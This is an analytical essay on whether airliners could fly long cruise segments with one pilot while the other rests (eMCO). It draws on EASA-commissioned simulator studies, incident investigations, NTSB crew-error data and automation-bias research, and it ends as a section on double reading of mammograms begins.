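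The lone pilot should abort the segment if equipment fails, the workload becomes too high or a difficult decision comes up. In the procedure for one simulator experiment, the pilot pressed a call button and the colleague returned to the cockpit, but could only watch and listen for the first 15 minutes. The two then held their briefing and divided up the work again. In a fire, the colleague might have to help immediately.

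A lone pilot who collapses cannot call the resting pilot, so the aircraft would need a monitoring system that detects the collapse, wakes the resting pilot and keeps the aircraft stable until that pilot takes over.

Pilots already sometimes fly alone during cruise, under a practice called controlled rest. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies and stays in frequent contact with the cabin crew. An eMCO segment would be about three times as long as the nap, and airlines would plan flights around it. On the longest flights, airlines instead carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while another sleeps.

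### What airlines would save

Manufacturers argue that automation already handles cruise well enough that one pilot could manage long stretches of it, with some additional systems, procedures and training. Airlines are interested because long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots, and a shortage of qualified pilots has added to that interest.

On a flight with ten hours of cruise, three pilots can each rest for 3 hours 20 minutes if two are always at the controls. Two pilots who alternated in 150-minute segments would each have two segments off, with up to 4 hours 20 minutes for sleep if recovery takes 20 minutes each time. The airline would need a third fewer pilots, and each could sleep longer but would fly alone for five hours.

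The saving depends on changing Europe's legal limits on how long pilots may be on duty. Zon and Roelen assumed that these limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit. Fuel, maintenance and airport charges would change little, while new cockpit systems, procedures and training would add costs.

If regulators did relax the limits, a flight might depend on its rest segments to stay legal. Pilots in the simulator experiments worried that aborting a segment could then mean having to land before reaching the destination. Relaxing the limits would make eMCO profitable, but it would also give the lone pilot a reason not to wake the resting colleague.

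### The European study

The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how a crew of two and a lone pilot would deal with 25 scenarios, including a fuel leak, a hijacking and an unexpected closure of airspace.

For the survey, Franklin posted an open invitation to European pilots on EASA's website. The pilots answered anonymously, which probably made it easier to admit to embarrassing lapses. They most often mentioned fatigue as a cause of incapacitation or impairment, and many had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Pilots who have had such an experience may be more likely to answer, so the survey shows that these incidents happen but not how often.

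Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe an experiment with nine crews (18 pilots) in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain rested while the other pilot stayed at the controls. On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. On a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated while the captain was away, and a second began to fail as soon as the captain sat down again. During the rest periods, the captains stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar until a researcher fetched them.

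The other experiment did involve sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had wanted ten crews to fly twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews (ten pilots), who flew once each. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded the sleep. Two crews completed a 150-minute segment undisturbed, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended. In the other three crews, the captain learned after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, which was a reason to wake the first officer, and the same fire broke out three minutes later.

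### Noticing that the pilot is ill or asleep

A pilot watches a colleague almost automatically, just by sitting in the next seat. Zon and Roelen think a monitoring system should notice incapacitation about as well as a colleague does. Their benchmark is a 1971 experiment in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. The other pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes.

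A camera might well detect closed eyes in less than ninety seconds, but a colleague also notices sweating, a change in skin colour or an instruction that makes no sense, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, Zon and Roelen cite Simons's finding that no single instrument can measure every kind of incapacitation. Sensors that record heart or brain activity might help, but Zon and Roelen expect pilots to reject them as too intrusive. Eye trackers are less intrusive but may fail in some lighting or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a lack of inputs would not reliably indicate incapacitation, because a healthy pilot in cruise may make none for a long time.

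Train drivers have a device that checks whether they still respond, and something similar could work in a cockpit. It would have to prompt the pilot often enough to detect a collapse in time without interrupting other work. A member of the cabin crew could also look in every 15 minutes, as some do during controlled rest. They would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice a subtle case. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

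Sudden collapse is rare. Zon and Roelen put the probability at about one in a million for commercial pilots aged 55 to 65. They do not give a unit, but if this is the risk per flight hour, a lone pilot would collapse on about one in 200,000 flights with five hours of solo flying. Simons et al. (2025) warn that such a collapse could be catastrophic because the pilot may have no time to wake the resting colleague. They conclude that eMCO needs reliable monitoring and alerting, and automation that keeps the flight safe until the colleague takes over.

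A few minutes' delay is likely to matter least during cruise, provided that the autopilot keeps working and the unconscious pilot does not slump onto the controls. Requiring a machine to match a colleague's time of 90 seconds may therefore be stricter than necessary when a pilot simply collapses. The requirement is more reasonable when a pilot is confused but still active, because that pilot can give the aircraft wrong instructions.

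Sleep is a much more common problem than collapse. Zon and Roelen report that 80% of the crews in the A320 experiment had high fatigue during the segment, but that was four of the five captains at the controls. The pilots had slept only about three and a half hours before they arrived at three in the morning, and they could not have the coffee or food they would normally have during a flight. Fischer and colleagues had no crews who flew the same route with both pilots awake, so they could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

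Being alone may have contributed to the captains' sleepiness. The two who completed a full segment rated their sleepiness at an average of 5 out of 9 at the start of the flight and 8.5 two hours later. Both said they were bored. One became less tired after the colleague returned, and attributed this partly to conversation and partly to having company again. Several captains believed they had briefly nodded off. If company helps keep pilots awake, the second pilot prevents some of the incapacitation that a monitoring system could only detect.

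A healthy pilot also needs the toilet about every two hours on average, and a segment can last two and a half hours. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue. Shorter segments would solve it but leave less time to sleep.

### Waking the second pilot

Because the resting pilot is still aboard, eMCO delays the backup that a second pilot provides rather than removing it. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers allowed 15 minutes for recovery in the A350 experiment and 20 in the A320 experiment, so a pilot who followed either procedure could still be impaired when it ended.

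Many pilots would probably not wait even that long. Captains in the A350 experiment started helping too early in five of the nine medical scenarios and six of the nine hydraulic failures. Several called the waiting period artificial. However, they had come from a coffee bar and had not been asleep, so they had little reason to sit still for 15 minutes. Some suggested that pilots should judge for themselves when they are ready. Zon and Roelen reject this because people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

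The best evidence that the delay may be harmless comes from the engine fire in the A320 experiment. Fischer and colleagues measured how long after the start of the fire the crews completed each step:

| Average time from start of fire (minutes) | First officer awake for about an hour (two crews) | First officer awake for about four minutes (three crews) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pressing the fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
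| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Clearing the fire warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent steps took almost the same amount of time. Most of the difference in how long it took to clear the warning came from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step urgent.

But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act. The captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The aircraft was equally safe, but this crew had no working backup. The first officers whose sleep the researchers could record had woken from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night should be worse. Grogginess also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the researchers mainly measured speed.

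Three crews are too few to reveal a serious problem. If crews with a groggy colleague failed to put out the fire one time in five, all three would still succeed about half the time.

Loss of cabin pressure leaves less time than a fire. At 35,000 feet, people may be able to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. Zon and Roelen doubt whether the resting pilot could wake up, realise what has happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time. They assume that an aircraft suitable for eMCO would start an emergency descent by itself, which would replace part of the missing backup.

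A sleeping colleague also affects what the lone pilot does. Captains in the A320 experiment moved less and made fewer calls because they did not want to wake the first officer. They were slow to abort the segment even after they realised the airport closure required it, and one captain then deliberately worked more slowly to give the first officer time to wake up. In the A350 experiment the sleeper was the lone pilot's boss, and almost all the pilots mentioned the social pressure not to wake somebody without a good reason. Five of the nine waited until the passenger's condition was critical. Some said they would have waited longer on a real flight.

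### Decisions made alone

In the A350 experiment, the first officer of one crew decided to divert to Lisbon with the sick passenger, overlooking that the airport was closed. When the captain came back, the captain also asked air traffic control for directions to Lisbon at first. The first officer discovered the mistake only when the two held their briefing and worked through the decision together. They went to Faro instead.

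Zon and Roelen use this case to show how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. It is a good example of joint judgement, because the first officer found his own mistake while explaining the situation to somebody else. It shows little independent detection, since the captain did not spot the error on returning. In another crew, a captain who had been back for some time also chose Lisbon at first. The crew would have lost only a few minutes if they had noticed the mistake soon enough, but it could have been more serious if they had noticed it during the approach.

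One of the nine crews made this mistake, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to almost 50%. No crew had two pilots awake throughout, so nobody knows how often such a crew would have made it.

In eight of the 18 flights, including the Lisbon one, the lone pilot chose to divert before the captain had returned and recovered. Four of those crews later changed the airport. A change does not necessarily mean the first choice was wrong, since two people can reasonably prefer different airports. Several captains said they would always want to take part in such a decision because they are responsible for the flight.

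Waiting for the captain can also be a mistake. After the hydraulic failure, one pilot kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain until the captain could take part, although the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that the pilots agree on diversion airports before the segment starts, so that the lone pilot can begin a diversion without making the whole decision alone. This would preserve some joint judgement, but only for problems the pilots had anticipated.

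Other results were more reassuring. The hydraulic failure required a long series of actions, and all nine pilots switched off the correct pumps by themselves. Many read the checklist aloud, much as they would have for a colleague. Most found the work hard. The median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 when the passenger fell ill, though two pilots gave it the maximum and two rated it zero. Several pilots thought an older or less automated aircraft would have been much harder to handle.

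One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the failure began. A warning sounded and he switched it back on. The warning did the job of a second checker, for an error its designers had anticipated. A warning is less likely to help when a pilot repeats a heading correctly to air traffic control and then enters a different one, because the aircraft cannot detect that the number is wrong. Sending instructions as text could solve this problem, but the necessary data link does not cover all airspace.

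Pilots also cross-check each other before doing something irreversible, such as shutting down an engine, which is a form of required consent. Niedermeier and Buch list three possible substitutes: the lone pilot could wait for the other pilot, a computer could check the action before allowing it, or the aircraft could carry it out automatically. Waiting may be dangerous in an emergency. A computer check can prevent a slip, but only the lone pilot is then responsible for the decision.

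Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking as a whole. Computers can check some predictable tasks. Lone pilots have to check their own work on the rest. A pilot who misses an error is likely to miss it again a minute later, so the error correlation in the joint-miss formula is probably high.

A second pilot does not catch everything either. With both pilots back at work, three of the nine crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, even though it still worked. This ruled out the nearer airports and added about an hour to a flight that was supposed to end as soon as possible. These crews may have wanted the extra safety margin, but Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the choice was deliberate.

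Pilots in the A320 experiment also raised a concern that no simulator flight could test. First officers learn by working next to experienced captains, and they would have less opportunity to do so if one of the two slept for much of the flight. An airline would not notice this loss for years. Newcomers had already lost one way to learn when the flight engineer's seat was removed.

### The burden of proof

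The regulator requires evidence that eMCO is at least as safe as the way of working it would replace, a test called an equivalent level of safety. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the manufacturers, who want the change, whereas in 1981 it counted against the unions.

Zon and Roelen found that under eMCO, pilot incapacitation would probably be detected more slowly and cross-checking would be weaker, and they saw no evidence that anything else would make up for this. They did not measure an accident rate for eMCO or prove it more dangerous than flying with two pilots.

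Airlines cannot collect accident statistics on eMCO before a regulator allows it, so much of the evidence has to come from simulators. Suppose that crews of two choose an unsuitable diversion airport 5% of the time and lone pilots 10% of the time. Researchers would need about 430 flights with each kind of crew to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Niedermeier and Buch had nine flights in each scenario and nothing to compare them with. They said that their experiment could identify hazards but not measure how likely those hazards are.

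The manufacturers also withheld information. They told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not how the systems would work or how well they could detect incapacitation, and they did not describe the systems that would support the briefings. Zon and Roelen therefore had to assess eMCO without knowing much about the equipment meant to make it safe, so EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit designs.

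A manufacturer could fairly object that this is weak evidence about a future aircraft with better equipment. Letting researchers test the equipment would address that objection. A company may keep a design secret for commercial reasons, but it cannot then expect a regulator to count the design as evidence of safety.

A better objection is that Zon and Roelen looked for equivalent safety in each scenario, whereas EASA's definition of eMCO refers to an equivalent *overall* level of safety. A change can make some situations more dangerous and still reduce the total risk. For example, if pilots slept properly during cruise and were more alert for the landing, that might outweigh a slower reaction to a rare failure at altitude. In the A320 experiment, only one of the two first officers who had a full segment to sleep in was clearly less tired than the captain afterwards. Fischer and colleagues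 note that the benefit may take about an hour to appear, which is longer than they measured.

The result also depends on what eMCO would replace. The survey shows that two pilots on duty are not always both alert. On a flight that already has only two pilots, planned sleep might replace some unplanned dozing, and Zon and Roelen compare an aborted segment to waking a colleague from controlled rest. On a flight that now carries three, eMCO would remove one of the two people who are supposed to be awake at the controls. The case for eMCO is therefore weaker on three-pilot flights, which are where the savings would come from.

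### Unions, manufacturers and regulators since the study

*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the organisations that advised the researchers, including the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer and the international and European pilots' associations. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating the project's website and decided that they should not present their work at public events. Fischer and colleagues think the politics may also have made it harder to recruit pilots. If so, the pilots who took part may not have been typical, though it is hard to say in which direction they differed.

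Pilots' unions oppose any reduction below two pilots. ALPA, the American union, hosts the medical paper by Simons et al. on its website. In the simulator debriefings, pilots raised more specific objections. They missed having someone to cross-check their actions, feared they would feel pressure not to wake a colleague, and doubted that they could stay alert alone for two and a half hours.

The unions also have an economic interest, since eMCO could remove one pilot in three from some long-haul flights, so their claims need checking. The study provides a partial check, because researchers from two aerospace centres reached similar conclusions about incapacitation and cross-checking. The researchers relied partly on what pilots told them, but pilots' interest in keeping their jobs does not affect the limits of eye trackers. Manufacturers and airlines stand to gain from the change, so their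 claims need the same scrutiny.

Not every pilot rejected the idea outright. One participant in the A350 experiment suggested trying eMCO first on North Atlantic routes, where pilots can exchange text messages with controllers and all the traffic is professional. A limited trial would produce evidence that simulators cannot, but it would expose passengers to a risk that nobody has measured.

EASA had become more cautious even before the final report. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). The agency now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" with systems that reduce pilots' workload and monitor their performance and alertness. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes this as a condition for any later move towards fewer pilots.

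EASA wants the new systems to prove their benefit in ordinary two-pilot flights first. This order is sensible because, while both pilots are still there, an airline can record which problems the machine detects, which ones the other pilot detects and which ones both miss. Calculating error correlation requires these records, and they can't be collected once the second pilot is away resting. Drowsiness is common enough to provide useful data fairly soon, but sudden collapses are so rare that even a large fleet would take many years to record enough of them. Pilots may also watch each other less closely once a machine is monitoring them too, which would make the machine look better by comparison.

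Some of these systems may use AI, and aviation is only beginning to get rules for it. EASA proposed general standards in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

In the United States, the FAA recently began requiring a second pilot again on some much smaller aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the agency ended a 40-year exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft. Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, reports that it took effect on 29 September 2026 and that models the FAA certified for a crew of two now need two pilots.

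The decision shows that a regulator may withdraw permission to fly with one pilot even after forty years, which is a risk for any airline that hires fewer pilots because it expects eMCO to last. It does not settle anything about eMCO itself, because on these jets one person could fly from takeoff to landing with no colleague aboard to wake.

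## What accidents show about having a second pilot

Airline pilots already fly alone for a few minutes when a colleague goes to the toilet. On two flights, nine years apart, something went badly wrong during such a break. Both times, the other pilot was healthy, qualified and a few metres away, but locked out of the cockpit.

### Ten minutes behind a locked door

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people aboard. The captain discussed the weather with the first officer, noticed nothing unusual and left the cockpit. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the first officer had a seizure. The Spanish investigation agency CIAIAC reconstructed the next ten minutes in *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321, registration D-AISO* (2024).

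During the seizure, the first officer switched off a flight-control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with 488 newtons. Pushing the pedal far enough to disconnect the autopilot takes 450 to 500 newtons, so the autopilot may have come close to disconnecting. It stayed on, corrected a slight roll and followed the planned route. Warnings sounded, but nobody could respond. An air traffic controller called three times without an answer, then heard another Lufthansa flight contact the next sector and assumed it was this one.

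The captain returned after eight minutes and tried five times to get in. He then entered an emergency code, which unlocks the door after a delay unless somebody inside prevents it. Before it unlocked, the first officer, pale and sweating, opened the door. The captain took control and landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later.

The autopilot flew the aircraft, as a second pilot would have done, and the warning system detected the strange rudder input. But the aircraft could not detect that its pilot was unconscious or fetch the captain. A colleague in the next seat would have noticed the seizure within seconds.

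On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. According to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the first officer waited until the captain had left the cockpit. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, he changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and ignored the controllers' calls and the blows on the door. About ten minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard.

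The second pilot's job includes watching their colleague, but this check had failed for months. The first officer had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and had flown on 35 days in the previous three months, yet none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern. Pilots at a large airline may fly together only a few times, so they have little basis for noticing a change in a colleague's behaviour. The captain's presence made the plan harder to carry out, which is presumably why the first officer waited until he was alone. He had also been alone when he selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the flight to Barcelona that morning.

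### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. In practice, a flight attendant enters the cockpit when one of the pilots leaves. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft, but can see that a pilot has collapsed, raise the alarm and open the door. BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought.

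Some airlines objected that bringing another person into the cockpit created a bigger security risk than it removed. A European task force knew of no incident that the practice had caused, although many airlines had followed it before 2015. EASA's *Summary of survey results SIB 2015-04* (2016) collected views on how well the recommendation worked. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the agency relaxed the recommendation in July 2016, letting each airline decide from its own risk assessment. Lufthansa later stopped requiring a second person because it concluded that the requirement did not make its flights safer.

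After the seizure, CIAIAC asked EASA to have airlines reconsider. EASA (2026) went further and in May reinstated two people in the cockpit as its preferred approach because, it said, a pilot alone might become incapacitated and lose control of the aircraft. The rule, originally a response to a deliberate crash, is now meant to protect against illness. EASA's reason also counts against eMCO, which would leave a pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, fifteen times as long as either of these pilots was alone after things went wrong.

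### When the other pilot is there

CIAIAC also searched European incident reports from 2019 to October 2024 and found 287 cases of incapacitation. In the vast majority, the pilots noticed they were unwell and told the rest of the crew. In three cases, a pilot suddenly collapsed and pushed on the controls, which disconnected the autopilot twice. In all three, the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over immediately.

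Australian investigators found that a pilot became incapacitated on about one in every 34,000 flights by larger airliners, most often because of a stomach illness. The sick pilot usually stopped working for the rest of the flight, and the other pilot finished it with little effect on safety.

A colleague who is mentally disturbed can be harder to deal with. BEA listed twelve events since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately crashed the plane, may have done so, or had a mental disturbance that affected safety. In 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight began talking incoherently about religion and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When the captain left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty captain, asked passengers to restrain the disturbed captain, and landed in Texas.

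On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the captain pushed the aircraft's nose down just before landing, and the first officer could not pull it up against him. On a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, the first officer was also in the cockpit and could not stop the captain from crashing the aircraft. Airliners have two pilots but no two-man rule requiring both to consent to an action. Either pilot can start a descent alone, so the other has to notice and undo it in time.

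### Crews that did not stop the error

In two American accidents of the 1970s, the crews were healthy, everyone was in place and the second check still failed.

On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot to investigate. The captain and first officer worked on the light while the flight engineer went below to look at the wheel, and a maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit helped. Somebody probably nudged the control column, which made the autopilot stop holding altitude. Nobody reacted to an altitude alert, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people. Having four people in the cockpit provided hardly more protection than having one, because all four were attending to the same fault.

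United Airlines Flight 173 had a landing-gear problem near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978. The captain circled for about an hour while the cabin crew prepared for an emergency landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) lists crew errors without naming the flights, but nine consecutive entries fit this accident. Five are errors by the captain, who set no time limit for preparing the cabin or for starting the approach, asked nobody to watch the fuel, did not work out how far the remaining fuel would take them, and kept circling. The other four are errors by the first officer and flight engineer, who did not express concern about the fuel in time or challenge the decision to keep circling. They had mentioned fuel to the captain but did not insist. For the second check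 to work, they had to notice the problem and persuade the captain to change the plan.

Airlines responded to such accidents with cockpit resource management courses. The courses later expanded to cover coordination with flight attendants, dispatchers and controllers, according to GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), and airlines renamed them crew resource management. They taught captains to delegate and invite doubts, first officers to state their concerns plainly, and crews to keep one pilot flying while others dealt with a fault. The NTSB later asked for simulator sessions in which pilots practise catching each other's errors, and for captains to practise being challenged as well as challenging others.

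### The 1994 count of missed challenges

The same 1994 study counted how often second checks failed. The NTSB conducted major investigations of 75 of the 293 accidents to American airliners between 1978 and 1990, and in 37 of those it cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. (One of the 37 was technically an incident.) Researchers identified 302 errors in these 37 cases. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37.

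Of these 70 failures, 53 involved an error that investigators had named as a cause of the accident, and another 12 involved an error that had contributed to it. First officers were responsible for 54 of the failures, mainly because the captain was usually flying.

Some errors were more likely than others to go unchallenged:

| Type of error | Share of all original errors | Share of unchallenged errors |
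|---|---:|---:|
| Procedures | 31% | 16% |
| Tactical decisions | 22% | 40% |
| Aircraft handling | 20% | 13% |
| Awareness of the situation | 8% | 19% |

In 17 of the accidents, the captain made a poor tactical decision (a choice such as whether to continue an approach) and the first officer did not object. Often the error was a failure to act, such as not breaking off an unstable approach. Such an error is much harder for a first officer to mention than a forgotten switch. The NTSB pointed out that it gives the first officer no obvious moment to speak up, and that questioning the decision can feel like questioning the captain's authority.

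Investigators could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice these errors or had noticed and kept quiet. The difference matters when deciding whether a machine could do the checking. A machine may detect more errors and is not afraid of the captain, but people can dismiss its warnings, as the flight engineer did in one of the accidents when he turned off the ground-proximity warning.

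The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. The captain was flying even in 13 of the 15 accidents that the NTSB considered least likely to be biased towards captains flying. If captains fly half of all flights, chance alone would produce 13 or more about 0.4% of the time. This may mean that first officers are worse at stopping captains than captains are at stopping first officers. But captains may keep the harder flights for themselves, and the NTSB drew no conclusion.

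Fatigue can affect both checkers at once. The NTSB compared six crews in which both pilots had been awake for more than 13 hours on average with six in which both had been awake for about five. The tired crews made an average of 12.2 errors, and the others made 8.7. The tired crews also averaged more failures to monitor or challenge, 3.2 against 2.3, but with so few crews that difference could be chance. Because two pilots on the same schedule tire together, a tired captain makes mistakes just when the first officer is least likely to catch them, which raises the error correlation in the joint-miss formula.

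According to *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, a review by the International Civil Aviation Organization found poor monitoring in half of 24 accidents in which crews flew into terrain. The National Transportation Safety Board found it in 84% of the accidents it reviewed, but it had selected accidents in which investigators had already blamed the crew.

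The NTSB could not test whether resource management training reduced these failures, because more than 90% of the pilots it had data on had the same classroom training status. That left almost no one to compare them with.

### Two pilots watching the same automation

If one pilot trusts a faulty display, a second pilot might still question it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in flight simulators. In a 1998 experiment, each of 25 airline pilots flew alone while automated systems failed in ways that other instruments revealed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures. The researchers then compared people working alone and in pairs, using students in a 2000 study and professional pilots in a 2001 study.

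Two students working together were as likely as one working alone to overlook a problem when the automation raised no alarm, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Warning the students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to overlook problems. Automation bias persisted in the professional crews too, and neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation had a detectable effect.

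If two pilots each miss 55% of failures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same failure only about 30% of the time. A crew that does no better than one pilot gets none of that benefit. Perhaps both pilots look where the automation directs them, or each looks less because the other is there. Cymek's inspectors did not loaf when they worked separately, so separation might help, but two pilots sit side by side in front of the same displays. These experiments could have failed to detect a modest benefit, but they are still the strongest evidence against relying on a second pilot to catch the automation's mistakes.

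### Commercial flights with one pilot

Some small aircraft already carry paying passengers with only one pilot. EASA commissioned a review of these flights, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), as part of the same project as its eMCO study. The review reports what happened when pilots became incapacitated in the United States between 1980 and 1989, but it does not compare accident rates for one and two pilots.

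In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The 32 cases on charters and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. With only 51 airline cases, the true chance of a bad outcome with two pilots could still be as high as 6%. The figures for lone pilots probably overstate the danger, because they come from accident data, and a charter pilot who fainted briefly, recovered and landed may not have been recorded. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since a pilot who stays unconscious cannot land an ordinary aircraft.

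Medical standards put a number on what the second pilot contributes. Under the "1% rule", which Rutten and colleagues mention, an airline pilot may have up to a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year. That is about one in a million per hour. The usual derivation assumes that a collapse is dangerous only during the 10% of a flight closest to takeoff or landing, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in a hundred:

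10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour

If the aircraft were destroyed every time a lone pilot collapsed, the risk would be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher. An autopilot that can land by itself would reduce that risk, and some small aircraft already have one. The rule may also underestimate the risk with two pilots. In a study that CIAIAC cites, the FAA found incapacitation or impairment on 47 American airline flights from 1993 to 1998, and two of those flights ended in nonfatal accidents.

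Overall accident rates would be a much less reliable guide, because a higher rate for single-pilot flights could come from differences in equipment, training or routes. Regulators accept less reliable systems in small aircraft than in large ones. In 2014, EASA proposed at least eight hours of initial resource management training for single-pilot flying in complex aircraft, compared with 24 hours for crews. Routes also differ, and when the NTSB looked at why commuter airlines had more accidents than major ones, it noted that commuter flights were often too low to avoid severe weather and that many of their airports had simpler landing aids. It also saw room for improvement in pilot training and experience.

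A better comparison would be between one-pilot and two-pilot flights in the same model. The HondaJet may fly with two pilots, or with one if its autopilot works and the required checklists are on board. Some of the Citations whose exemption the FAA has ended might offer a similar comparison. But owners who fly themselves differ from professional crews, and an operator may add a second pilot because a trip looks difficult or the captain is new to the aircraft. Second pilots would then be more common on riskier flights, which would make having one look less safe than it is.

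### Errors that never become accidents

Accident files contain nearly all of the second pilot's worst failures and almost none of the successes. The NTSB's study of third crew members on bad approaches has a similar limitation.

This is why NTSB's 31 cases out of 37 cannot tell us how often first officers miss errors. NTSB acknowledged that it could not compare these crews with crews on uneventful flights. Suppose that second pilots catch a share *d* of the errors that would otherwise cause an accident. If they failed to prevent 31 accidents, the number they did prevent is:

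accidents prevented = 31 × d / (1 − d)

| Share of dangerous errors caught | Accidents prevented for every 31 that happened |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 31 |
| 90% | 279 |
| 99% | 3,069 |

All three rows are compatible with the same 31 accident reports. To choose between them, researchers have to know what happens on normal flights.

In a line operations safety audit, observers sit in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights and record errors, whether anyone catches them, and what follows. They typically record a few errors per flight, and crews catch roughly half of them. That suggests the first row, but a 50% catch rate is probably too low for dangerous errors. Many of the errors that crews leave alone are trivial, such as a missing callout, and pilots may have noticed some of them without saying so. Crews can also get several chances to catch a serious error. With three independent 50% chances,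 they would catch 87.5% of such errors and prevent 217 accidents for every 31 that happened. The chances are correlated, so the true catch rate would be lower.

These audits can also overstate the second pilot's contribution, because pilots often catch their own mistakes and a lone pilot would still catch those. To measure it, an observer has to record who noticed each error and judge whether the other pilot would have found it in time. The observer's presence may also make the crew more careful.

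The best available figure for how often pilots notice a problem in a colleague comes from the survey of European pilots. On average, they identified a subtle incapacitation about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, according to Rutten and colleagues. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would notice one roughly three times every two years. The figure includes severe fatigue and relies on the memories of pilots who volunteered to take part.

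The FAA study recorded 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (Rutten and colleagues give a tenth of that, but 39 cases in six years would then imply about 870 million flight hours, so the higher figure fits better.) The survey's rate is more than 4,000 times the FAA's. Much of the difference comes from definitions, because the FAA counted only pilots who could not perform any duties, while the survey includes colleagues who were just very tired. But even if the survey's rate is a hundred times too high, pilots notice a colleague in trouble far more often than official figures record. Most of these flights presumably landed normally, so nobody had a reason to investigate them.

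## Replacing the second radiologist in breast screening

A trial with 100,000 women can show what happens when a breast screening programme removes many of its second checks, because about five of every 1,000 women screened in Sweden turn out to have breast cancer. Plane crashes are much rarer, too rare to measure the second pilot's contribution by counting them.

### How two radiologists read a mammogram

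In double reading, two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram for anything suspicious. If neither finds anything, the woman hears that her result is normal. If they disagree, some programmes ask a third radiologist to arbitrate, while others hold a consensus meeting, in which two radiologists look at the images again and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, the two readers work without seeing each other's verdicts. If either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus meeting, so one reader alone cannot clear a woman. In Malmö, the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, and readers refer cases they find difficult.

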